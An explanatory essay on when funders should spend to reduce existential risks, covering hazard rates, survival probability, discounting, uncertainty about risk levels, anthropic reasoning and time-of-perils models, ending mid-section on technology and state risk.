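# Uncertain Trends in Threats to Humanity and When to Spend on Reducing Them

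## The choice between spending now and spending later

Foundations, governments and private donors spend money to lower the chance of global catastrophes such as a war between great powers, a nuclear exchange, an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over advanced artificial intelligence. The worst of these would be existential catastrophes, events that end humanity or permanently destroy most of its potential. Funders have to decide when to spend as well as what to fund. A foundation with $1 billion could give it all away within two years, invest it and give away only the returns, or save most of it for a decade that looks more dangerous than this one.

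Whether to spend now or later depends partly on how the threat will change. If it is at its worst today, a funder who waits will pay for protection after the worst has passed, but if it is still growing, a funder who spends quickly may have no money left when protection matters most. Nobody knows with much confidence which threats are at their worst now and which are still growing, and a funder who keeps the money invested until this is known is choosing to wait.

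### Hazard, survival and cumulative risk

The hazard rate, h, is the chance per year that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. The risk trajectory is the path of h over the years, and it differs between threats. The Effective Altruism Forum's overview page *Timing of existential risk mitigation* contrasts asteroids, which pose a roughly constant risk over time, with climate change, which is likely to have moderate effects soon and potentially large ones in the long term.

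To survive ten years the world has to get through each of them in turn, so the yearly survival chances multiply. Two years at a hazard of 1% leave a survival chance of 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. When the hazard changes continuously, the product becomes

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ h(u) du)

Here S(t) is the survival probability, the chance that no catastrophe has happened by year t. The integral is the summed hazard, the area under the hazard curve up to year t. Cumulative risk, 1 − S(t), is the chance that a catastrophe has happened by year t.

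Terms vary between papers. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses the same survival formula but calls the area itself "cumulative risk". That area can exceed 1, so it cannot be a probability. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) instead defines total existential risk as the cumulative probability of a catastrophe over time.

Under the formula, a steady hazard of 0.1% a year adds up to a 63% chance of catastrophe over a thousand years, and to near certainty over ten thousand. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that humanity has a nonzero chance of surviving in the long run only if the area under the entire hazard curve is finite, which roughly means that the hazard must eventually fall towards zero. Whether it will is disputed. The "time of perils" hypothesis holds that risk is high now and will later drop permanently to a very low level.

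### Two risks with the same total

Suppose one threat's annual hazard rises evenly from 0.1% to 0.5% over fifty years, while another's falls evenly from 0.5% to 0.1%.

| | Rising hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Summed hazard, years 0–25 | 5% | 10% |
| Summed hazard, years 25–50 | 10% | 5% |
| Survival to year 25 | 95.1% | 90.5% |
| Survival to year 50 | 86.1% | 86.1% |
| Cumulative risk over 50 years | 13.9% | 13.9% |

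The average hazard is 0.3% a year in both cases, so the summed hazard over fifty years is 15%. The cumulative risk is slightly lower, about 14%, because the hazard in a later year only matters if the world has survived until then. A forecast of "14% over the next fifty years" would be right about both threats. But two thirds of the falling hazard's sum comes in the first twenty-five years, compared with only a third of the rising hazard's.

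Suppose a funder has enough money for one programme, which halves the hazard for ten years and has no effect afterwards. With the falling hazard, running it in the first decade cuts the fifty-year risk from 13.9% to 11.9%, while running it in the last decade cuts the risk only to 13.3%. With the rising hazard, the last decade gives 11.9% and the first gives 13.3%. In both cases, the better timing reduces the risk by more than three times as much for the same price.

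However, a programme that permanently halves the hazard is always better to fund today, at least if no other considerations apply, because every year of delay is a year without protection. The loss from delay still depends on the hazard's trajectory. A funder who buys permanent protection in year 25 instead of today gives up a third of the reduction in summed hazard if the hazard is rising, and two thirds if it is falling. So a funder needs to know how the risk is spread over the period and whether the protection will last, and a single probability for the whole period shows neither.

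### What else pulls spending earlier or later

A dangerous capability could appear well before most people expect it, and money still invested by then will not have paid for any protection. Waiting for a firm date may not help. In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that uncertainty about AI will probably persist until the events arrive, when only blunt responses remain.

One reason to spend later is that invested money grows. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project on the timing of work against existential risk, Ord estimated that money earning a real return of a few percent would hire twice as much labour two or three decades later. Another reason is that knowledge improves. Ord used the term "nearsightedness" for the problem that someone who spends a decade on a distant threat may find out afterwards that she picked the wrong threat, worked on the wrong part of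 it, or did work that others would have done anyway.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done early has less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, and that early work on steering or enlarging the field produces ten times as much value. These are guesses, not measurements. If they are even roughly right, no single decision about when to spend suits a whole budget, because some kinds of work keep their value when postponed and others lose most of it. Some research also has to go through many stages in sequence, so extra money in the final year cannot make up for a late start.

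A funder may also achieve more by spending now if many others will pay for the same work later. How much more depends on how quickly additional spending becomes less effective.

### Diminishing returns

Most problems show diminishing returns. Each further unit of money or work achieves less than the one before because the funder has already paid for the best projects. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) proposes that when a problem's difficulty is very uncertain, the chance of solving it rises, very approximately, with the logarithm of the resources spent on it. Every doubling of resources then adds the same amount to the chance of success, and the value of one more unit is proportional to 1/x, where x is the total that the problem will receive before somebody needs the solution. For example, an extra $1 million is worth ten times as much on a problem that will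 get $100 million in all as on one that will get $1 billion. Cotton-Barratt recommends modelling a problem's difficulty directly when people have a better idea of it.

In the fifty-year example, diminishing returns favour splitting the budget between the two halves. Suppose that protection does not last, that unspent money earns nothing, and that each doubling of spending in a twenty-five-year half removes the same fraction of that half's hazard. If returns did not diminish, the whole budget should go to the more dangerous half. With these logarithmic returns, the best plan divides the budget in proportion to the hazard, because that makes the last dollar equally valuable in each half. Two thirds of the budget goes to the first half and one third to the second if the hazard is falling, and the reverse if it is rising.

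The choice also depends on whether returns diminish with total spending or with spending in each year. In Cotton-Barratt's formula, x is a running total, so a dollar of research in 2027 counts the same as a dollar in 2035 if both arrive before the deadline. A commenter on Ord's essay used the same logic to dispute the idea that early workers achieve more, arguing that if they do the easiest work, they leave less of it for those who come later, so the total is unchanged. That objection is much weaker if a field can absorb only so much money in one year. Organisations need time to find and train staff, so a field that receives ten years of money in its tenth year will waste a good part of it.

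### Discounting for catastrophe is different from impatience

Economists compare benefits in different years using a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit loses weight for each year it is delayed. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026), which guides the appraisal of public projects in the United Kingdom, sets the rate at 3.5% for the first thirty years. This consists of 0.5% for pure time preference, or impatience, 1.0% as an allowance for catastrophic risk, and 2.0% because people are expected to be richer, so an extra pound will do less for them.

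Impatience and catastrophic risk both reduce the weight of later benefits in this sum, but for different reasons. An impatient person gives a later benefit less weight even if it is certain to arrive. A person who discounts for existential catastrophe multiplies the benefit by S(t), the probability that people will still be there to enjoy it at time t. Under a constant hazard h, S(t) equals exp(−ht), which has the same form as ordinary exponential discounting, so the two are easy to confuse.

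Discounting for the hazard differs from discounting for impatience when the hazard changes over time. A benefit due in year 25 keeps 90.5% of its value under the falling hazard and 95.1% under the rising one, while a benefit due in year 50 keeps 86.1% under both. Impatience at 0.5% a year would leave about 88% in year 25 and 78% in year 50 under either hazard.

People can reject impatience on moral grounds. In its response to a review of the British discount rate, CETEx recommends setting impatience to zero, because any higher figure favours present generations over future ones. HM Treasury keeps impatience in its main calculation but asks for a second one without it when a proposal runs beyond fifty years. The catastrophe term cannot be rejected on moral grounds, so someone who thinks it is too high has to show that the risk of catastrophe is lower.

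However, the Treasury's 1.0% is a poor guide to the hazard of extinction. It allows for disruptions such as natural disasters, and it includes a small premium because the benefits of public projects tend to rise and fall with income. If the full 1.0% were the annual hazard of existential catastrophe, the chance of such a catastrophe within fifty years would be 39%.

Disasters that people survive can push the discount rate down. Freeman and Groom's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026), an independent report that the Treasury commissioned, recommends 3% for standard projects but only 1.5% for "social insurance" such as pandemic preparedness, which helps most when society is doing worst. A poorer society would value that protection more. The prospect of a pandemic that most people survive therefore gives future protection extra weight, whereas the prospect of one that kills everyone reduces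 its weight.

A UK government policy paper says that a high catastrophe term implies society should consume relatively more in the near term. That follows for anyone who has to take the hazard as given, but the biggest difference for funders of risk reduction is that their spending can change it.

*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) describes a possible feedback loop in which people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction discount the future more heavily, focus more on the present, and find it harder to return to a safer path. If people care about their descendants, extinction risk has a stronger effect than ordinary mortality, because having children is a hedge against one's own death but not against extinction. A funder whose money lowers the risk can draw a different conclusion, because high risk this decade makes the benefits of the next century less certain but also raises the value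 of protection now.

### Who faces the choice, and why they disagree

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes one large funder's decision to spend faster. The organisation, formerly Open Philanthropy, is funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. It committed $168 million to AI safety and security in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and by its own account was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million to $65 million, then to more than $150 million in part of 2026. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that she and Moskovitz are approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that will use up their fortune.

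Coefficient Giving gives two main reasons to spend soon. The first is that AI capable of transforming society may arrive within a few years. The second is that new donors may soon enter the field, so existing organisations should grow now to use that money well. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate of $370 billion in new philanthropic assets if the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to about $40 billion. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, all seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, so they too will have to decide whether to spend now or later.

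Small donors also have to choose between giving now and giving later. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman writes that he normally gives away 50% each year and was considering using savings to give more before money from Anthropic donors arrived. Donors have less reason to give early to work on a problem if they expect these new donors to neglect it. Governments seldom hold an endowment, so their choice is usually whether to pay for something like pandemic preparedness in this budget or a later one.

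Some of the disagreement is about when advanced AI will arrive. Ord advised leaving most specific research for later decades. He relied on a survey whose median estimate for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, and he thought most of the AI risk was 25 to 35 years away. Cotton-Barratt objected a year later that uncertainty about the date was a reason to do more early work, since only people active now can work on dangers that arrive early, while many people will be able to work on those that arrive late. Coefficient Giving is planning around much earlier dates than Ord's, which alone could explain much of the difference in their advice.

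Other disagreements would remain even with a perfect forecast of the hazard. People differ over whether impatience should count at all and over how quickly money loses its effect, on which there is little evidence. Coefficient Giving holds that resources are worth more today than in two years because organisations need time to hire and plan. That is an experienced funder's judgement about a field that is growing very fast, and it may not apply to nuclear risk, where the deadline and the expected influx of money are different.

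## How doubt about the level of risk changes expected risk over time

The fifty-year example assumed that the funder knew both hazards exactly. In practice she has only a range of plausible figures, and averaging over that range makes a constant hazard of unknown level behave, in expectation, like one that falls over time.

Suppose someone is sure that a threat's hazard is constant and thinks it equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a year. Her expected hazard today is the average, 1.05%. Imagine 1,000 worlds that match her beliefs, 500 with each hazard. After a century, about 452 of the safer worlds are left, but only 68 of the more dangerous ones. Someone living in one of these 520 worlds, with no other clue about which kind it is, should put the chance of the higher hazard at 68 in 520, or 13%.

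| Years survived | Worlds left at 0.1% | Worlds left at 2% | Chance that the hazard is 2% | Expected hazard per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 50% | 1.05% |
| 50 | 476 | 184 | 28% | 0.63% |
| 100 | 452 | 68 | 13% | 0.35% |
| 200 | 409 | 9 | 2% | 0.14% |

Every 36 years or so of survival halves the odds that the higher hazard is the true one, so the expected hazard falls towards 0.1%. The chance of surviving all 200 years is 42%. It would be only 12% if the hazard were known to be 1.05%.

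### When the hazard could take any value

Two candidate hazards are easy to follow but unrealistic. A common way to spread belief over all positive values is the gamma distribution, in which the probability density of a hazard h is proportional to h^(k−1) exp(−θh). Its average is k/θ. Surviving t years multiplies the density by exp(−ht), which changes θ to θ + t and leaves k alone. The expected hazard after t years of survival is therefore

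k/(θ + t)

and the chance of surviving that long is (θ/(θ + t))^k. The starting belief works roughly as if somebody had watched for θ years and counted k catastrophes. After another θ years without one, the expected hazard halves.

The expected hazard falls faster when there is more doubt at the start. If the average is initially 1.05% and k = 1, which represents a lot of doubt, the expected hazard drops to 0.51% after a century. With k = 10, which represents much less doubt, it drops only to 0.95%. Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) give the same result in different notation in *Why wait?*, and recover a constant rate as the doubt disappears.

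Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, used the case k = 1 to explain a pattern in people's choices. Many people prefer $50 now to $100 in six months, yet do not prefer $50 in three months to $100 in nine. A constant, known hazard of losing the reward cannot produce this, because the six-month wait reduces the reward's value by the same proportion whenever it starts. If the hazard is uncertain and its probabilities follow an exponential distribution with mean m, the value of a reward falls with delay t as 1/(1 + mt), a hyperbola that is steep at first and then flattens. Said (2018), in *Hyperbolic discounting*, explains that a deal that still stands after 80 months probably has a low hazard, so it will probably still stand after 100.

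Someone who discounts for this reason has no cause to change her mind later, because she becomes less worried after surviving three months, just as she expected. But the people in the experiments apparently do change their minds and take the $50 once it is immediate. Tannira and Bettencourt also report that mortality alone predicts discount rates ten to a hundred times smaller than those observed in humans and animals. Sozou's mathematics is sound, but uncertain mortality explains at most a small part of people's impatience.

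### The same averaging applied to discount rates

Economists reached a similar result while working on climate change and nuclear waste. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) asked how to value benefits centuries away when nobody knows what return capital will earn by then. He argued for averaging discount factors (today's value of a future dollar) rather than discount rates.

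For example, suppose capital will earn either 1% or 5% a year forever, with equal probability. A dollar due in 200 years is worth 13.5 cents today in the first case and less than a hundredth of a cent in the second, an average of 6.8 cents. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give a quarter of a cent. Almost all the value comes from the 1% case, and the further ahead the benefit is, the closer the effective discount rate gets to the lowest possible rate.

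Weitzman also showed that when each candidate rate is constant, the effective rate falls at a speed equal to the variance of the candidate rates, weighted by how much value remains under each. The same equation holds for hazards, with survival chances as the weights, so the expected hazard falls fastest while the hazard rates that are still plausible differ widely.

The economist Christian Gollier then carried the cost forward instead of bringing the benefit back to today. A dollar invested for 200 years grows to about $7 at 1% and about $22,000 at 5%, an average of roughly $11,000. A project costing $1 today must therefore return $11,000 in 200 years by Gollier's method, compared with less than $15 by Weitzman's. Both methods look reasonable, but Gollier's effective rate rises over time towards the highest possible rate.

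Gollier and Weitzman's *How Should the Distant Future be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (2009) resolved the conflict by accounting for how much an extra dollar is worth in each case. Nearly all of the $11,000 comes from the future in which capital earned 5%, where people are so rich that another dollar hardly helps them. Once the probabilities reflect this, the two methods give the same rate, and it declines towards the lowest possible value. At least part of the doubt must be about something permanent, because the rate would not keep falling if returns always drifted back to a known average. Weitzman's *Risk-Adjusted Gamma Discounting* (2009) found that even moderate risk aversion can significantly strengthen the decline, because it puts more weight on futures where capital is unproductive.

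Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, applied Weitzman's result to extinction in a comment on the forum post *The discount rate is not zero*, and another commenter replied with Gollier's puzzle. The puzzle matters for the value of invested money, because comparing dollars requires choosing a date, but it does not affect the chance of survival. If the hazard is either 0.1% or 2%, the chance of surviving 200 years is the average of the two survival chances.

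### A lower expected hazard does not make the world safer

The hazard stayed the same in each of the 1,000 worlds. The expected hazard fell because most of the dangerous worlds suffered a catastrophe and dropped out of the average. In the nine dangerous worlds that remain after 200 years, people still face a 2% chance of catastrophe every year. The danger itself falls only if something in the world changes, such as disarmament or a better vaccine.

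The hazard can also rise while people are learning that it was lower than they feared. Suppose that both candidate hazards grow by 2% a year as dangerous technology spreads, so that they double about every 35 years. The expected hazard, given survival, then takes this path:

| Years survived | 0 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected hazard per year | 1.05% | 1.26% | 1.12% | 0.77% | 2.0% | 5.5% |

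The expected hazard rises at first because growth in the hazards raises it faster than the loss of dangerous worlds lowers it. It then dips for some decades as those worlds disappear, before climbing steeply because almost every surviving world has the lower hazard, which keeps growing. Someone who lived through the dip could easily mistake it for lasting safety. In general, the expected hazard rises whenever the average yearly increase in hazard across the surviving hypotheses exceeds the variance of their hazards. At the start of this example, growth of about 0.9% a year is enough to make it rise.

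People disagree about whether the real hazard will rise or fall. *The discount rate is not zero* lists three reasons it could rise: existing threats linger, people keep creating new ones, and dangerous capabilities keep getting easier to acquire. Shulman expects the hazard rate to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives, partly because cheap detection and sterilisation would protect people from biological threats and AI systems could enforce treaties. We cannot settle this from humanity's survival so far, because it provides little evidence about technologies that did not exist in the past.

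### What this means for when to spend

If the expected hazard is highest now, that is only a partial reason to think protection is worth most now, as the two-hazard example shows. The programme considered earlier halves the hazard for ten years and then stops working. Its value here is how much it adds to the 42% chance of surviving 200 years.

| | Programme runs in the first decade | Programme runs in the last decade |
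|---|---|---|
| Hazard is constant, at an unknown 0.1% or 2% | +0.3 points | +0.3 points |
| Hazard really falls, along the same expected path | +2.2 points | +0.3 points |

Both rows have the same expected hazard in every year and the same chance of survival without the programme. But when the hazard is constant, the programme's timing does not affect the chance of reaching year 200. A first-decade programme mostly saves worlds with the 2% hazard, and nearly all of those are lost later anyway. When the hazard itself falls, a world that survives the first decade faces less danger in later decades. A funder who mistakes a fall in the expected hazard for a fall in the hazard itself would overestimate sevenfold how much the early programme raises the chance of reaching year 200.

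Early spending still gives more protection in the years before a later programme would start. The first-decade programme raises the chance of reaching year 50 by 2.2 percentage points if the hazard is constant and by 3.4 points if it really falls, whereas a programme that starts in year 190 has no effect before then. Funders who care mainly about people alive this century therefore have good reason to act early. For funders who care only about whether humanity survives into the distant future, an unknown constant hazard gives no reason to hurry with temporary protection, so the best timing depends on other considerations, such as investment returns.

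The chance of surviving into the distant future also depends heavily on the low-hazard cases. The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* discusses the 0.1% annual extinction risk in the Stern Review, a British government report on climate change. At that rate, the chance of surviving 10,000 years is less than one in 22,000. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thought the 0.1% rate was at least ten times too high. Someone who finds 0.1% and 0.01% equally credible should put the chance of surviving 10,000 years at about 18%, almost all of it from the lower rate. This weakens the philosopher David Thorstad's argument that persistent risk makes the far future count for little, because his argument depends on near certainty that the hazard will stay high.

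Over longer periods, an even smaller credence in low risk can account for most of the expected chance of survival. A forum comment, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, criticises a model in which the yearly risk never drops below 1 in 10,000, since this leaves a chance of about 10⁻⁴³ of lasting another million years. Giving a 1% probability to a yearly risk of one in a billion would raise that chance to about 1%. *The discount rate is not zero*, by contrast, treats the long-run rate as a constant average of unknowable fluctuations and estimates that humanity will last 8,200 more years in expectation. Averaging works for fluctuations within a single history, because survival depends only on the summed hazard, but it gives wrong results when the doubt is about which level the hazard fluctuates around.

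When the level of risk is uncertain, delaying lasting protection loses less than the average hazard implies. If the annual hazard is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2%, humanity can expect another 1,000 years in the first case and 50 in the second. A programme that permanently halves the hazard doubles either figure, so about 95% of the expected gain comes from the low-hazard case. Delaying the programme by fifty years loses about 8% of the expected gain, whereas a calculation using the average hazard of 1.05% would put the loss at 41%. Weitzman similarly advises leaning towards the climate policy that would be best if the low discount rate turns out to be the true one.

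However, that conclusion depends on the programme working equally well in both cases. Suppose the money would permanently cut a 2% hazard to 0.1% but do nothing for a world that is already safe. The whole gain of 950 expected years is then in the high-hazard case, and a fifty-year delay loses 63% of it. A particular programme may therefore have most of its value in dangerous worlds even if most of the long-run value is in safe ones. To estimate how much value a delay would lose, a funder has to consider what her money would change in each case.

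### Whether survival counts as evidence

The reasoning so far treats survival as evidence that the hazard is low. The obvious objection is that, as *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* points out, any observer will find that her own species has survived so far, however dangerous the universe is.

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, argued that people systematically underestimate how often catastrophes that destroy observers occur. An earlier toy model in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates this. Suppose a past catastrophe had a 50% chance of happening, and humans had a 10% chance of surviving it if it did. Only about 9% of the histories that still contain humans would include the catastrophe. People who estimated the catastrophe's probability from these histories would therefore put it far too low.

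Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, rejects the claim that this biases estimates drawn from the historical record. In the discussion under a forum post of the same title by Rose (2024), Trammell worked through a small example. The world lasts two years at most, and the chance of extinction at the end of a year is either 1/2 or 1/10, with equal prior probability. If you find yourself in the second year, ordinary updating lowers the probability of the higher risk from 50% to 5/14, or about 36%.

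Trammell then checked the two main rules for reasoning about one's own existence. Under the self-sampling assumption, people reason as if they were randomly chosen from all the observers in the actual world. Under the self-indication assumption, they also give more weight to possible worlds with more observers. Both rules give a probability of 5/14. To keep the probability at 50%, a person would need a rule that fixes the date first and then applies her original beliefs to the worlds that still have observers. Trammell doubted that anyone endorses such a rule.

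In his view, the valid part of the anthropic shadow argument doesn't depend on observers. If an event has never happened, its past frequency of zero underestimates its probability, just as the frequency of rain during a dry spell underestimates the chance of rain. In both cases, the remedy is to start with a reasonable prior and lower it the longer the event fails to occur. The formula k/(θ + t) does this and never reaches zero.

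Lukas Finnveden replied in the same thread that the rules give different answers when there are several inhabited planets. With two, self-sampling gives 38.5% and self-indication still gives about 36%. Both figures are well below 50%, so survival remains evidence of lower risk. Trammell traced the difference to the Doomsday Argument, which holds that if humanity were going to last a very long time, we would be surprisingly early members, so a short future is more likely than we would otherwise think.

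That argument can raise the starting estimate of risk considerably. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses a version of it to conclude that the annual risk of global catastrophe exceeds 0.2%, and argues that giving more weight to universes with larger populations does not avoid this result. But even someone who starts with a higher estimate should lower it with each year that humanity survives.

The rules of anthropic reasoning are still unsettled. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, propose conditioning on all the evidence a person has while recognising that it could have been different. They report that substantive conclusions then do not depend on which group of observers a person counts herself among, provided the group is large enough. They apply this approach to life elsewhere in the universe, but it would also let humanity's survival count as evidence,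 since humanity could have died out.

For natural catastrophes, the dispute may matter little to a funder. *A Pin and a Balloon* defends the anthropic shadow but finds that in most plausible cases it shortens the Earth's habitable future by a factor of ten to a hundred, which still leaves at least millions of years. More worryingly, it claims that a sterilising catastrophe may be long overdue, so a small human action, such as further warming of the climate, could trigger it. If so, a long record without such a catastrophe would be poor evidence about what happens once people disturb the system.

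## Risk that stays constant, peaks or passes

Humanity's past survival is weak evidence about how the risk will change, so models of the value of reducing it start by assuming a path for the risk over time. The simplest assumption is that the risk stays constant.

### The same risk in every century

Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century, and each century it survives has the same value, v. The chance of surviving the first i centuries is (1 − r)^i, so the expected value of the future is a geometric series:

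V = v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r

Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, credits Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski with a model in which the future is worth four centuries of human life at a risk of 20% per century, and 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1%.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* concludes that if risk stays constant, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. Suppose a programme cuts this century's risk, r, by a fraction f and has no effect afterwards. The chance that it averts a catastrophe is fr. If a century is worth v, a world that survives this one is worth v/r, counting both this century and the future after it. Multiplying the two gives fv, because r cancels out. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century of human life whether the risk was 20%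 or 2%, since a higher risk makes the programme more likely to avert a catastrophe but leaves less future to save.

Under other assumptions, higher risk lowers the programme's value more. If the programme removes a fixed amount of risk, say one percentage point, its value is 0.01v/r, which is a hundred times smaller when the risk is 20% than when it is 0.2%. The same ratio holds for a proportional cut if the value of each century grows linearly, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the first. Thorstad concludes that people who believe existential risk is very high have less reason than optimists to think reducing it is overwhelmingly important.

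Protection is worth more if it lasts. If each century has value v and risk r, cutting the risk by a fraction f in every future century is worth f/(1 − f) × v/r. At 20% risk, a permanent 10% cut is worth five ninths of a century, compared with a tenth of a century for a cut that lasts only one century. For small cuts, permanence multiplies the value by about 1/r, which is 5 at a risk of 20% and 100 at a risk of 1%. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) applies this to a hypothetical $250 billion biosecurity programme that lowers biological risk by 1%. With a total risk of 20% per century and the highest of three estimates of the biological risk, a life-year costs $50 to $200 if the cut is permanent and $250 to $1,000 if it lasts one century. A funder who expects other dangers to remain high should therefore pay a smaller premium for lasting protection.

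A constant risk gives little reason to hurry. If the world survives a century of delay, it is in the same position as before, so the only loss from delay comes from the chance that it does not survive. If the risk is 20% per century, waiting a hundred years reduces the value of both temporary and permanent programmes by 20%. That is about 0.2% a year, so any higher real return on invested money would favour waiting, provided that protection does not become more expensive and returns to spending do not diminish.

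### A dangerous period that ends

Thorstad accepts that one assumption can combine a high risk today with an enormous value of reducing it, namely the time of perils. Suppose that the risk is r for N centuries and then falls to q for good. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is now worth

fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − q)/q

The first part is the gain within the dangerous centuries, and it is never more than fv. The second is the greater chance of reaching safety, multiplied by the value of a safe future. *High risk, low reward* gives these values, in centuries of human life, for a 10% cut when r is 20%:

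| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Reducing risk has large value only if the dangerous period is short and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who has the same daily chance for a year. The first should spend heavily on surviving until Monday. The second will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

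The result about pessimism also fails if the dangerous period is short. The factor r(1 − r)^(N−1) rises with r until r reaches 1/N, then falls. If the danger lasts two centuries, a higher risk makes a proportional cut more valuable, up to a risk of 50% per century. If it lasts ten centuries, the cut's value peaks at 10%. Whether pessimism strengthens the case for reducing risk therefore depends on how long the danger is expected to last.

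The end of the dangerous period is effectively a deadline for funders. In the case where the danger lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.1%, cutting risk by a tenth in either of the first two centuries is worth 16 centuries, because humanity has to survive both. The same cut in the third century is worth only 0.06 centuries. Temporary protection therefore does about as much good early in the dangerous period as late in it, and almost none afterwards. Protection that lasts through both dangerous centuries is worth 32 centuries, and starting it a century late halves that.

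### Will the danger end?

Most people who think existential risk is high blame powerful technology. Thorstad points out that future technology will probably be even more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will rise. Anyone who expects the risk to fall a hundredfold or more needs to explain why, and he finds the usual explanations too weak.

One argument that risk will fall is that humanity will become wiser. Ord, for instance, hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. If one of them began to act for everybody in the world, the number of people it cared about would rise at most twentyfold, and so would the importance it gave to preventing extinction. This increase is far smaller than the fall in risk that the table requires.

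Another is that humanity will settle other planets. That would protect it against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risk over the next century at one in ten thousand, out of a total of one in six. Most of his total comes from engineered pathogens and AI, and a colony on Mars would be poor protection against either. Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks, because it raises too many separate questions. For many people who hold the hypothesis now, that is the main argument, so his case is incomplete where it matters most. (The philosopher William MacAskill has broader doubts about whether our era is unusually important.)

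Carl Shulman objects to the constant-risk model itself. A known risk of 50% per century would leave humanity a chance of about 10⁻³⁰⁰⁰ of lasting a million years, a typical lifespan for a mammal species. He calls this absurd. Allowing for uncertainty about future risk changes the value of the 10% cut a great deal. The cut is worth 0.1 centuries if the risk stays at 20% forever, and 16 centuries if the risk falls to 0.1% after two centuries. Even with a probability of only 1%, the second case adds 0.16 centuries to the expected value, more than the first case adds with a probability of 99%.

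Thorstad has shown that the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis are inconclusive. But to rescue the conclusion that reducing risk is only modestly valuable, he would have to show that the hypothesis is extremely unlikely.

Shulman also worked through Ord's estimates, which put the risk at about one in six this century and one in six for all later history. Preventing a catastrophe now is then worth only a sixth to a third less than preventing one after this century's danger has passed. The other person in the exchange suggested a 10% risk this century and 90% afterwards, but did not think these numbers were very likely to be right. With those numbers, if short-term work helps only this century while better institutions help in every century, the institutions are probably the better use of money. The example is useful for checking how much the answer depends on what comes after this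 century.

### Risk that fades, and risk that comes in steps

Besides a sudden drop to safety, the research organisation Rethink Priorities has considered risk that decays gradually and a series of "great filters", separate periods of danger that a civilisation has to survive.

Suppose the risk is 20% this century and halves each century after that. Humanity then has a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. Cutting the first century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, adds 1.6 percentage points to that chance. The same proportional cut adds 0.7 points in the second century and 0.3 in the third, so temporary protection does more good early. A permanent cut of a tenth adds 3.1 points if it starts now and 1.4 if it starts a century later. Because later centuries carry much less risk here, making the cut permanent only doubles the value of acting now, compared with a fivefold increase when the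 risk stays at 20%.

Calendar dates matter less when the risk comes from great filters. Suppose there are three, each with a 20% chance of ending civilisation, so that 51% of civilisations get through. Halving the risk of any one filter raises that share by 6.4 percentage points, whichever it is and whenever it comes. Something that halves all three risks, such as a lasting improvement in how governments handle dangerous technology, adds 21.7 points if it is in place before the first filter and 13.6 if it arrives just after. Spending on a particular filter can therefore wait until shortly before that filter, if the work can be done in that time, but spending on general protection should come sooner.

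Humanity faces a transition risk when it passes through a change, and a filter is an extreme form of this risk. A state risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* takes this distinction from the philosopher Nick Bostrom and gives asteroid strikes as an example of a state risk and the creation of the first superintelligent AI as an example of a transition risk. On the graph of humanity's chance of survival in *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, a state risk makes the line slope downwards and a transition risk makes it drop vertically. The chance of surviving to a date after the drop is the same whenever the drop comes, unless the timing affects the size of the drop or the slope that follows.

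Humanity often faces ongoing risks and the risk of a dangerous transition at the same time. If a risky technology would end the other risks once people have it under control, delaying it prolongs exposure to them. If those risks total 0.1% a year, a ten-year delay lowers the chance of survival by about one percentage point, so the delay is worthwhile only if the extra time makes the transition safer by roughly that much.

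### Why faster growth can reduce state risk

Technology is the obvious candidate for what moves the hazard along its path, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner start from a hazard that depends only on the level of technology, A. They add up the hazard over levels of technology instead of over years:

∫ h(A) dt = ∫ h(A) ÷ (dA/dt) dA

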